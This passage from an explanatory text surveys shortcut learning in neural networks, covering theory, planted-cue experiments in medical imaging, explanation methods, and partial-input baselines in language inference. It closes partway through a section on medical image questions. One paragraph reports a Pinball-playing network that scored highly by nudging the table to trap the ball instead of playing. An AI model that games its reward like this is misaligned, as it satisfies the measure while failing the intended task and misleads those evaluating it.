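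Later theory has extended the proofs, though still only for small networks. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined features and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose real task is "exclusive or", in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. A cue that needs only a straight boundary competes with the real feature during training and eventually suppresses it. The paper also notes that some popular remedies, including one based on reweighting, rely on theoretically unjustified assumptions about what a network has learned.

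However, a cue is simple only relative to the alternatives. In the star-and-moon experiment, the shortcut was an "exclusive or", and the network still learned it instead of shape.

### How one feature starves another

In the second calculation, the symptom's weight grew more slowly because the cue already gave the right answer in most cases. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, called this "gradient starvation". Frequent features reduce the gradient available for learning rarer ones, so the network learns the rarer ones more slowly.

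*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the term in its title. A feature's strength reflects how strongly the network's output can vary along it before training begins. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both.

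The proof simplifies the problem by assuming two classes, two features, and a network so wide that its internal features hardly change during training. Such a network behaves approximately like a model that is linear in its parameters, which is called the neural tangent kernel regime.

A thought experiment from earlier work illustrates the idea. A network learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Once it has learned to follow the arrows, its loss is zero, and no gradient remains from which it could learn chess, even though every page contains the information it would need. Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is still reliable when the network is used, starvation keeps the network from fitting weaker patterns that might be accidental.

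Their experiments used larger networks and more realistic data, but one of the best-known results is weaker evidence for starvation than it seems. In Colored MNIST, a network has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit's colour usually matches its label. An ordinarily trained network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test in which the link between colour and label was reversed. But 25% of the labels in the dataset are flipped at random, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time, while colour agrees 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the part of the training data. Following colour is therefore the best rule for these data, as following file length was in the first calculation, and a network would fail the test even without starvation.

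Their result on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is stronger evidence. The network had to distinguish blond hair from dark, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. With ordinary training, it was 94.6% accurate on average but only 40.4% accurate on the worst group, blond men. A different penalty in the loss, designed to stop the learning of one feature from suppressing the learning of another, raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2%. Since the photographs were the same, they must have contained information that ordinary training had not used. However, the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each class, which makes the comparison less controlled.

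*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) tracks how a network learns a two-class version of Colored MNIST. The network learns colour quickly at first, and the digit becomes dominant only later, as the symptom does in the second calculation. But randomness in the data can keep colour dominant, and the step size and the number of examples per step also affect the outcome. Whether a network recovers from an early shortcut may therefore depend on settings that its builders chose for other reasons.

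### Why exceptions do not always correct the rule

Classifiers rely on backgrounds even when the animal's shape determines the label and the background is sometimes wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues noticed that existing explanations don't cover this, because some assume that the intended feature is an imperfect guide to the label and others that it is harder to learn than the cue. To find out why classifiers still use the cue, they studied tasks without these complications. In these tasks, the intended features determine the label through a linear boundary, and the cue takes two values and is right in most cases but not all.

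Their argument uses the maximum-margin classifier, the linear rule with the smallest weights that still classifies every training example correctly by at least a fixed amount, called the margin. When a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent gradually approaches this classifier. For the symptom and the cue, the maximum-margin classifier gives the cue no weight, which is why the model in the second calculation eventually recovers.

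In real images, by contrast, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate the classes grew with the number of training examples, perhaps because a larger collection contains more awkward cases. They saw this in collections of both digits and photographs. This growth favours the cue even when training time is unlimited, because a rule that uses the cue for the majority needs the intended features only for the few exceptions. Its weights on those features can then be much smaller than if they had to separate the whole collection.

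They proved bounds on how far the rule then depends on the cue. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole collection. In simplified form, for a cue of size 1:

1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the cue ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, the weight on the cue is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then changes the score by at least 1.6, which turns a correct answer with a margin of 1 into a wrong one. As r approaches 1, the upper bound falls to zero and so does the cue's influence. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and it relies on the observed growth of the weights without explaining it. But it shows that a few counterexamples in the training data are not enough to stop a model from relying on a shortcut, even if the model fits all of them.

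### Predictivity and availability

How well a feature predicts the label and how easily a model can use it are separate properties. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call them predictivity and availability. They varied the two independently in generated data with a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature indicated the correct class 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so as often or less. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, like the cue in the second calculation, which was five times the size of the symptom.

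Some reliance on the less predictive feature can be reasonable, so they compared each trained model with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data and counted only the excess reliance as bias. Small nonlinear networks were biased towards the more available feature, sometimes even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks were more biased. In the image experiments, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the colour of the larger shape. This may help explain why backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object, so often become shortcuts.

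Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear models, which they assessed after training. When the classes overlap, as they did in these data, a linear model has a single best set of weights, and a feature that is five times as large ends up with a weight one-fifth the size. Amplifying a feature therefore affects how quickly the model reaches its final predictions, but not the predictions themselves. This is consistent with the second calculation, where a linear model relied on the cue because of its size, since that calculation follows the model during training.

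For nonlinear networks, they derived the direction of the bias. In their approximation, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 70% of the time has a μ of 0.52. The network would therefore be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature was amplified about 2.5 times as much as the other. The derivation assumes a very wide two-layer network and simplifies its equations. The difference between the features also appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure they use, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

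The two properties may also be harder to separate in practice than in generated data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), whose theory mainly concerns linear networks, reports that a shortcut became more available, by the paper's own measure, as its correlation with the label increased. Training would then favour a cue that predicts the label well both for its predictiveness and for its greater availability.

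### Equal scores, different rules

Under the theories so far, repeated training should produce the same shortcut as long as one cue is much easier than the alternatives. By contrast, D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure "underspecified" when many rules score equally well on held-out data and nothing in the procedure reliably chooses among them. Minor choices, such as the random numbers used to set the starting weights, then determine which rule the system learns.

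The paper's simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Data from this period can be used to estimate the growth rate, but not β and D separately. A β of 0.6 with a D of 2 gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but in the standard equations the first epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once and the second with about 30%.

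D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, in clusters, and a model that predicts a trait from a person's genes can use almost any variant in a cluster and predict equally well. The researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from the clusters. The models performed about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied much more on participants classed as non-British. A model's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135), so choosing the model with the best held-out score would have been a poor way to find one that transferred well.

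One way to tell these explanations apart is to train the same system several times with different random starts and test each version on shifted data. If all the versions fail in the same way, the cause is probably the data or a strong bias towards one cue. If they differ widely, the training procedure is underspecified and may be able to produce a better rule. D'Amour and colleagues applied this approach to deep networks for images, language and medical records, and report evidence of underspecification in all three areas.

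### From small networks to large pretrained ones

Developers build many current systems by taking a model already trained on a very large collection of text or images and training it further on the task at hand. The two calculations apply to such systems to different degrees.

If the best information about urgency that anyone could extract from the files agreed with the label 80% of the time, and file length agreed with it more often, a model of any size that minimised the loss would follow file length. A larger model could do better only if it found information in the files that a smaller one missed, and enough of it for the real evidence to outweigh the cue.

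The second calculation depends heavily on where training starts. Suppose earlier training had already given the model a clear representation of the symptom, so that this representation also had size 5. The symptom's contribution would then grow in proportion to 12.5 and the cue's in proportion to 10, so the symptom would contribute more from the first step. But earlier training could just as well make the cue more prominent. For example, a model trained on a lot of text may already represent length very clearly.

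The theorems do not show which of these happens, because they concern linear classifiers, small networks with random starting weights, or networks whose internal features stay nearly fixed. The last assumption leaves out the learning of features, which pretraining is meant to provide.

Experiments suggest that the problem persists in pretrained image models. Hermann and colleagues found that the availability of the background also affected models pretrained on ImageNet. D'Amour and colleagues started from one image model pretrained on a much larger collection and trained 30 versions of it. The versions had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, about 86%, but the researchers still found the procedure underspecified in ways that matter when the images change. Neither result shows whether larger models rely less on shortcuts than smaller ones.

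## Experiments with planted cues and impossible tasks

The theoretical calculations work because they list every input the model can use, which nobody can do for an X-ray or a photograph. Experimenters regain some control by setting a task that should be impossible to solve from the input, so that any success must come from an unintended cue. They can also add or remove a cue and see whether the output changes.

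### Predicting diet from knee X-rays

In a December 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients, which the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project, had collected at five clinics (Witherspoon, *Beer, beans, and medicine*, 2025). The patients had reported their own habits when they enrolled. The team trained a separate ResNet-18, a standard image network, for each question, and the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans.

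ZME Science mistakenly reported these AUCs as accuracies of 73% and 63%. The researchers ruled out chance as the explanation, but they did not think the knees contained any real information about bean consumption.

A difference between clinics could be enough to produce such a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two clinics have 1,000 patients each, and that 500 patients at the first and 250 at the second avoid refried beans. A network that recognised only the clinic would give everyone at the first a higher score. The first clinic has two-thirds of all avoiders and 40% of the patients who eat beans. Given a random avoider and a random bean eater, the network would score the avoider higher with probability 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.40 and tie with probability 0.47, so its AUC would be 0.40 + 0.47/2, or about 0.63.

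The team also trained networks to recognise which clinic an X-ray came from. According to ZME Science, the networks identified the clinic with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and the patient's race with 92.1%, and could also recognise the X-ray machine's manufacturer. These figures may be AUCs rather than accuracies, since the outlet confused the two measures elsewhere. The outlet suggests that the placement of labels, or of the black boxes that hide patients' details, could reveal the clinic. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* adds that networks could predict the year in which an X-ray was taken.

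In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, a separate paper on the same collection, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted the clinic with over 95% accuracy and found that patients' demographics and outcomes differed significantly between clinics. A network could therefore identify the clinic and use it to help predict the patient's outcome.

Health Imaging reports that when the researchers removed variables such as the clinic or the machine's manufacturer, the models still picked up other patterns. In *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from Dartmouth Health, the hospital group that led the study, Hill says that a network prevented from learning one such element will learn another it had previously ignored. The statement describes the attempts to eliminate these biases as only marginally successful.

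The task was "impossible" only in a loose sense. If men and women differ in how often they drink beer, an X-ray that reveals a patient's sex carries some information about whether that patient drinks it. This information would come from the patient's body rather than the clinic's equipment, so it might also be predictive at other clinics. The study is therefore stronger evidence that networks can predict a label from indirect cues than that all such cues are artefacts of data collection.

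*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a commentary on the language people use about AI, discusses the knee study alongside the danger that networks will find chance associations even in random numbers. A held-out test would expose that kind of overfitting, but it would not catch a network that relied on differences between clinics.

Health Imaging quotes the researchers' warning that a model's ability to learn a variable does not mean it uses that variable when trained for another task. Retraining without the variable doesn't establish whether the original model used it, either. If the score barely changes, the original model may have ignored the variable, or the new model may have found a substitute. To learn what a particular model relies on, experimenters have to keep the model unchanged and alter the image.

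### The same lesion with and without a mark

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, did this with a skin-cancer classifier approved for sale in Europe as a medical device. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas and 107 of them benign moles, before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, the ink surgeons use. They then cropped the images to remove the ink and tested the classifier again. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

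| Image | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Benign moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The AUC fell much less because the researchers had marked every lesion. The ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas together, so their order changed less than the number of scores above the threshold. In a clinic where doctors mark only some lesions, a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma, and an AUC from uniformly marked images does not reflect that.

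The cropped images produced even fewer false alarms than the original images without ink, so cropping must have changed something else that affected the classifier's output, such as the amount of surrounding skin or the size of the lesion in the picture. Comparing the first two rows gives the fairest measure of the ink's effect.

Winkler and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) could count their cue, a coloured patch used for colour calibration, because they trained their own classifier on images from a public archive, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

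The team trained VGG16, a standard image network, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. Its specificity was 0.750 across all the test images, but 0.999 for benign images with a patch and 0.537 for those without one. The classifier therefore wrongly flagged nearly half of the benign lesions that had no patch beside them.

The researchers then reversed the link between patch and label by pasting patches from benign images into malignant ones. They discarded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images. Sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, meaning that the classifier missed 292 of the 361 cancers, up from 41 before the patches were added. These missed cancers are more dangerous than the false alarms that the ink had mostly caused.

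They also removed patches from benign images by inpainting, using a second network to fill the patched region with plausible skin. Specificity on these images fell from 0.999 to 0.788. The classifier still recognised most of them as benign, so it had also learned something other than the patch. But it did better on these images than on benign images that had never contained a patch, which suggests that patches tended to appear in the easier cases.

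Any change to a picture could confuse a classifier, so Nauta and colleagues tested whether the editing itself had lowered the scores. When they painted skin over the places where they had inserted patches, the scores did not fall in the same way, so the patches had not lowered the scores by hiding something important. But a classifier retrained on images with the patches painted over, which had little opportunity to learn that patches meant "benign", also became less sensitive when the researchers inserted patches. Its sensitivity fell from 0.839 to 0.512. They suggest that the patches were unfamiliar to it. Part of the original classifier's larger fall could also have a cause other than the shortcut, such as the unnatural look of a pasted patch.

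### Is ink legitimate evidence?

One could argue that the commercial classifier was right to use the ink, since the ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, such as how a lesion feels or how fast it has grown. A dermatologist looking at the same photograph might also take the ink as a hint.

Whether ink predicts the label at a given clinic depends on which lesions the doctors there mark. In Winkler and colleagues' experiment, the classifier wrongly flagged 16% of benign moles without ink and 54% of them with it. If doctors at a clinic marked one benign mole in ten, and the ink had the same effect there, the overall false-alarm rate would be about 20%. At a clinic where doctors marked every lesion before photographing it, the rate would be 54%. Ink might therefore be an acceptable cue at the first clinic but would be a poor one at the second.

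The stronger argument against relying on ink is that it may only give users information they already have. Suppose a doctor thinks a lesion has a 20% chance of being a melanoma and marks it. The software finds nothing in the lesion itself to change that estimate, but it has learned that ink multiplies the odds of melanoma by four. A doctor who treats the result as an independent opinion will raise the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%, and so count the same suspicion twice.

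The objection holds for some uses. If a laboratory wanted to sort photographs by urgency after doctors had examined the patients, the doctors' suspicions would be useful information. The laboratory would still have to check that its doctors mark lesions in the same way as those who supplied the training images. But software that advises the doctor who marks the lesions should not depend on those marks. Winkler and colleagues recommend avoiding markings in images that a network will analyse.

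The coloured calibration patches have no similar defence, because nobody suggests that doctors add them when they have judged a lesion to be harmless. The patches are linked to harmless lesions in the ISIC images, but that link would fail in a photograph of a cancer with a patch next to it.

### How a heat map is made

Nauta and colleagues knew about the patches before testing for them. Developers who don't know what to look for often turn to explanation methods, which identify the parts of an input, or the internal features, on which a model's output depended. The most familiar methods produce a heat map, also called a saliency map, in which brighter areas had more influence. In the simplest version, the software feeds a picture into the network and records the score for one answer, such as "horse". It then calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change that score. This is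 the score's gradient with respect to the pixel, and the software colours each pixel according to the size of its gradient. *RoentMod*, a paper about editing chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, gives a similar description.

Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the score itself among the pixels. It works backwards from the output through the layers. In its basic form, each unit passes its share of the score back to the units that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed.

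A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how this works. It has three inputs, a horse's shape, a hurdle and a line of text in the corner, and each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Two intermediate units combine them:

unit A = shape + hurdle

unit B = hurdle + 3 × text

score for "horse" = A + 2 × B

If all three are present, A is 2, B is 4 and the score is 10. LRP assigns 2 points of the score to A and 8 to B. The shape and the hurdle contributed equally to A, so each receives 1 of its points. The text contributed three times as much to B as the hurdle did, so it receives 6 of B's points and the hurdle receives 2. In total, the shape receives 1 point, the hurdle 3 and the text 6. On a heat map, the corner with the text would be brightest. The map would be correct in this case, because removing the text lowers the score from 10 to 4.

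Real networks have many more units and include steps that are not simple sums, so removing an area need not change the score by the amount shown on the map. A map also shows where an influential feature is, but not what it is. A bright corner could reflect the text, its colour or the edge of the picture. The knee study included heat maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls spurious. A map can always highlight some part of a knee, even when the network is predicting whether the patient likes beans.

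### The horse and the source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent scores on the held-out test for horses.

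The neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a source tag identified where the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. No one had noticed the tags because people rarely look through thousands of photographs one by one, and the held-out pictures contained them too.

The researchers then confirmed the heat map's result by editing the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's response but hardly affected the neural network's. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heat map alone because they show that the tag itself changed the classifier's output.

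They also made heat maps for a network that played the Atari game Pinball very well. As training progressed, the flippers stopped appearing on the maps. The network had learned to move the ball to a high-scoring switch and keep it there by nudging the table, which the game allowed without penalty. A real pinball machine would have ended the turn after a few nudges.

Checking heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a partly automatic procedure, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It makes a heat map for every picture in a class and then groups similar maps with spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. Large gaps between successive eigenvalues suggest that the maps fall into distinct groups. A person can then examine a few maps from each group instead of all of them.

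SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two groups, they highlighted the source tag, which had a different position in portrait and landscape pictures. Researchers had already identified the tag in earlier work, so this result shows that SpRAy could recover a known shortcut.

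The researchers had already inspected the neural network's heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing a fault. SpRAy revealed that the network sometimes recognised aeroplanes by the border of the picture. The software had padded the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly a plain blue that continued the sky. Changing the method of padding strongly affected the network's output. In this case, an explanation method led people to a cue they hadn't suspected, although a person still had to look at the groups and recognise what they had in common.

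### Can explanations reveal an unsuspected cue?

We can't estimate from successes like this how often the same methods miss a shortcut, because nobody knows how many shortcuts there were to find. Researchers can solve this problem by planting the cue themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

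The researchers then checked whether each model had learned the cue. They added the cue to pictures that the model had not assigned to the altered class and counted how many answers switched to that class. If more than 85% switched, they counted the model as relying on the cue. As sound models for comparison, they used those for which fewer than 10% of answers switched for every cue and class.

They tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as "contains a hospital tag", for which the user has supplied examples. Influence functions rank the training examples by their effect on a given prediction.

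When the researchers knew the cue was a tag and used pictures that contained it, the heat maps usually highlighted the tag. The team compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For the bone-age task, the four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. These methods were much less effective at revealing the blurred background, and so was TCAV, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

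The maps also gave false alarms. When the researchers added a tag to pictures and gave them to a model that didn't rely on the tag, the maps still resembled the ideal map for one that did, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61 for bone age. A developer who saw the tag highlighted on such a map could wrongly reject the model.

To imitate a developer who doesn't suspect the cue, the team compared maps from flawed and sound models on ordinary pictures without it. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault, but some of their figures are less decisive. On the bone-age task, the two sets of maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the team's own scale. Still, a developer normally has only one model and no sound version to compare it with. A map of a picture without a tag also can't highlight the tag.

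*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that some explanation methods may work even for unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare all types of method on the same scale. Both positions can be true if explanations contain traces of a shortcut but people can't easily interpret those traces.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked them how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

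| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among participants who had not been warned, seeing any kind of explanation lowered the flawed model's rating by a point, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. The median rating fell below 3 only among participants who had been warned and could see TCAV's results. They could use those results to confirm a suspicion that the warning had given them.

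Almost all participants in the wolf experiment noticed the snow, which seems to conflict with this result, but they were looking at pictures with snow in them, and snow is easy to recognise and name. Adebayo and colleagues worked only with images. For text, they cite Bastings and colleagues, who found that how well such methods worked depended on the task, the cue and the dataset.

### Looking for cues inside the model

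Other researchers look for shortcuts in a model's internal activity instead of in the picture. Before giving an answer, an image network converts each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the embedding, such as which scanner produced the picture. If the probe succeeds, the embedding contains information about the scanner. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for medical imaging, combines several ways of looking for shortcuts in embeddings. It is motivated by the concern that a shortcut in a large pretrained model's embeddings can spread to systems built on that model.

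A successful probe has the limitation that the knee researchers described. It shows that information about the scanner is available to the system, but does not show that the system uses it. To find out, researchers would have to alter or remove that information and see whether the diagnosis changed.

Probes and TCAV also require someone to name the suspected cue in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what those inputs have in common. If a feature responds to hospital tags, researchers can switch it off and see whether the model's answers change.

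In principle, this could reveal a cue that nobody had thought of. But a person still has to interpret the features, and judging from Adebayo and colleagues' results, a tag will probably be easier to recognise than a slightly blurred background. A convincing test would use their design. One team would plant cues in some models but not others, and a second team would have to identify the flawed models without knowing which cues to look for.

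### Why planted cues do not show how common shortcuts are

Experimenters choose planted cues to make the effect easy to study. Adebayo and colleagues altered pictures from only one class and kept models as flawed examples only if the cue changed more than 85% of the relevant answers. Natural cues may be weaker, harder to see or mixed up with the evidence that the system is supposed to use. The coloured patches were not planted in the training data, but the researchers chose that archive because they already knew about the patches. The share of models that fail in experiments like these reflects the experimenters' choices, so it does not estimate the share that fail elsewhere.

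Researchers can plant cues to measure how well an audit detects shortcuts, but the measurement applies to natural cues only if they are equally detectable. Suppose that in tests with planted cues, an audit catches 60% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. It then flags 20 of 100 models in a real audit. If it does equally well on natural cues, about 20 of the 100 models are flawed, since it would flag 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. But if it catches only 30% of models with natural shortcuts and still wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, about 50 are flawed, since it would flag 15 of those 50 and 5 of the other 50. To choose between these estimates, researchers would need an independent way to find natural shortcuts that the audit missed.

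## Tests that withhold the information the task requires

Researchers can use a partial-input baseline to look for shortcuts in an existing dataset without planting a cue or guessing what the cue might be. They delete the part of every input that the task depends on, keep the labels, and train a model on what remains. If the model still predicts the labels well, the remaining part must contain clues to them.

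A model's score on partial input needs to be compared with chance, or with the score for always giving the most common label, and also with the score of a model that has the whole input. If the partial-input score is close to the whole-input score, the missing part adds little to performance on that test.

Outsiders can't retrain large commercial models, so they usually withhold part of the input only during the test. This is easier than retraining, but the result also depends on how the model responds to an incomplete question, and some models refuse to answer.

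### Judging an inference from one sentence

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). To build SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 pairs, researchers showed paid online workers a photograph's caption and asked them to write one sentence of each kind. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradicting sentence said that a woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. Without the caption, nobody could know whether that sentence contradicts it.

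In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. The classifier used only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

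The cues seem to come from the workers' habits. An easy way to contradict a caption is to negate it or to describe someone sleeping, so "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" became signs of contradiction. So did "cat", probably because many captions were about dogs. For sentences that had to follow from the caption, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", which both appeared in their instructions' example. Sentence length also differed between the labels. These patterns are hard to notice by reading one pair at a time, because every pair can be correctly labelled even when some words appear more often with one label than with others.

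*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) applied the same kind of test to ten datasets. On six of them, including SNLI (69.0%), a model given only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a system that read both sentences (80.6%). *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports a score of 62.6 from the second sentence alone on a clinical dataset where chance is 33.3, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in sentences written by language models.

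Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading systems that read both sentences. They split the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which the one-sentence classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. The best system scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on the cues. However, a system that used only the same cues as the one-sentence classifier would have failed on nearly all the hard pairs, so the best system must have learned something more. The hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, in which case the 21-point gap overstates the system's reliance on the cues.

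### How "not" gives away the answer

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports stronger evidence from a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions. The system has to choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim; the other makes it support the opposite claim. The table shows one item, slightly reworded, and a mirrored version in which the claim is negated.

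| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Right assumption | Other search engines do not send users to Google | All other search engines send users to Google |
| Wrong assumption | All other search engines send users to Google | Other search engines do not send users to Google |

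To solve the original item as intended, a system has to know that Google is a search engine and that people have no real choice if every alternative leads back to it. The rule "choose the assumption containing 'not'" gives the right answer without that knowledge.

In 64% of items across the whole dataset, only one of the two assumptions contains "not", and that assumption is the right one 61% of the time. Someone who chose it in those items and guessed in the rest would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57%. On the test items alone, this rule is right only 52% of the time when it applies, which is barely better than guessing.

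BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did much better. Its best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. Its best run still scored 71% when it was given only the two assumptions, without the argument. It must therefore have combined many cues, and Niven and Kao found that it relied less on "not" than simpler models did.

They then added a mirrored copy of every item to the test. An item and its mirror contain the same two assumptions but have opposite answers, so any rule that looks only at the assumptions gets exactly one of the two right. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, even though it now had the claim and the reason as well. Because BERT had the full input, this result shows how it was solving the task, not just what the dataset allowed.

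Niven and Kao also try to account for all of the original 77% by adding up the gains from separate partial inputs. This is less convincing, because they use the best of 20 runs for each input. In the median run, giving BERT the reason or the claim along with the assumptions lowered its score.

The dataset's creators had come close to finding the problem. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that when they added mirrored items to the training data, their networks did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task from words and phrases alone. In hindsight, the mirrored items had probably removed the cues their networks could learn.

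### What high and low scores establish

A high partial-input score proves that the data allow a shortcut, but not that models use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. A model given the whole input may have learned the intended task, since the same label could be predictable either way. To find out whether a model uses the shortcut, researchers have to edit the input, as in the surgical-ink experiment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) traces this approach for inference models to work by Srikanth and Rudinger in 2022. A high score also doesn't identify the cue, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes.

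A low score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts, either. In the star-and-moon experiment, a network that received only the vertical position of each object would have scored at chance, because the shortcut combined vertical and horizontal position. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives similar examples from SNLI. Second sentences about a crying boy have different labels, so they are little help in predicting the label on their own. But in the paper's examples, the label is "contradiction" whenever the first sentence of such a pair contains the word "camera". A model could learn that combination without understanding either sentence, and a baseline that received only the second sentence would miss it.

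### Medical questions without their images

More recent studies have applied the method to general-purpose models that accept both text and images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, with and without the accompanying images. It also used a set of 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. The table shows the accuracy of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o.

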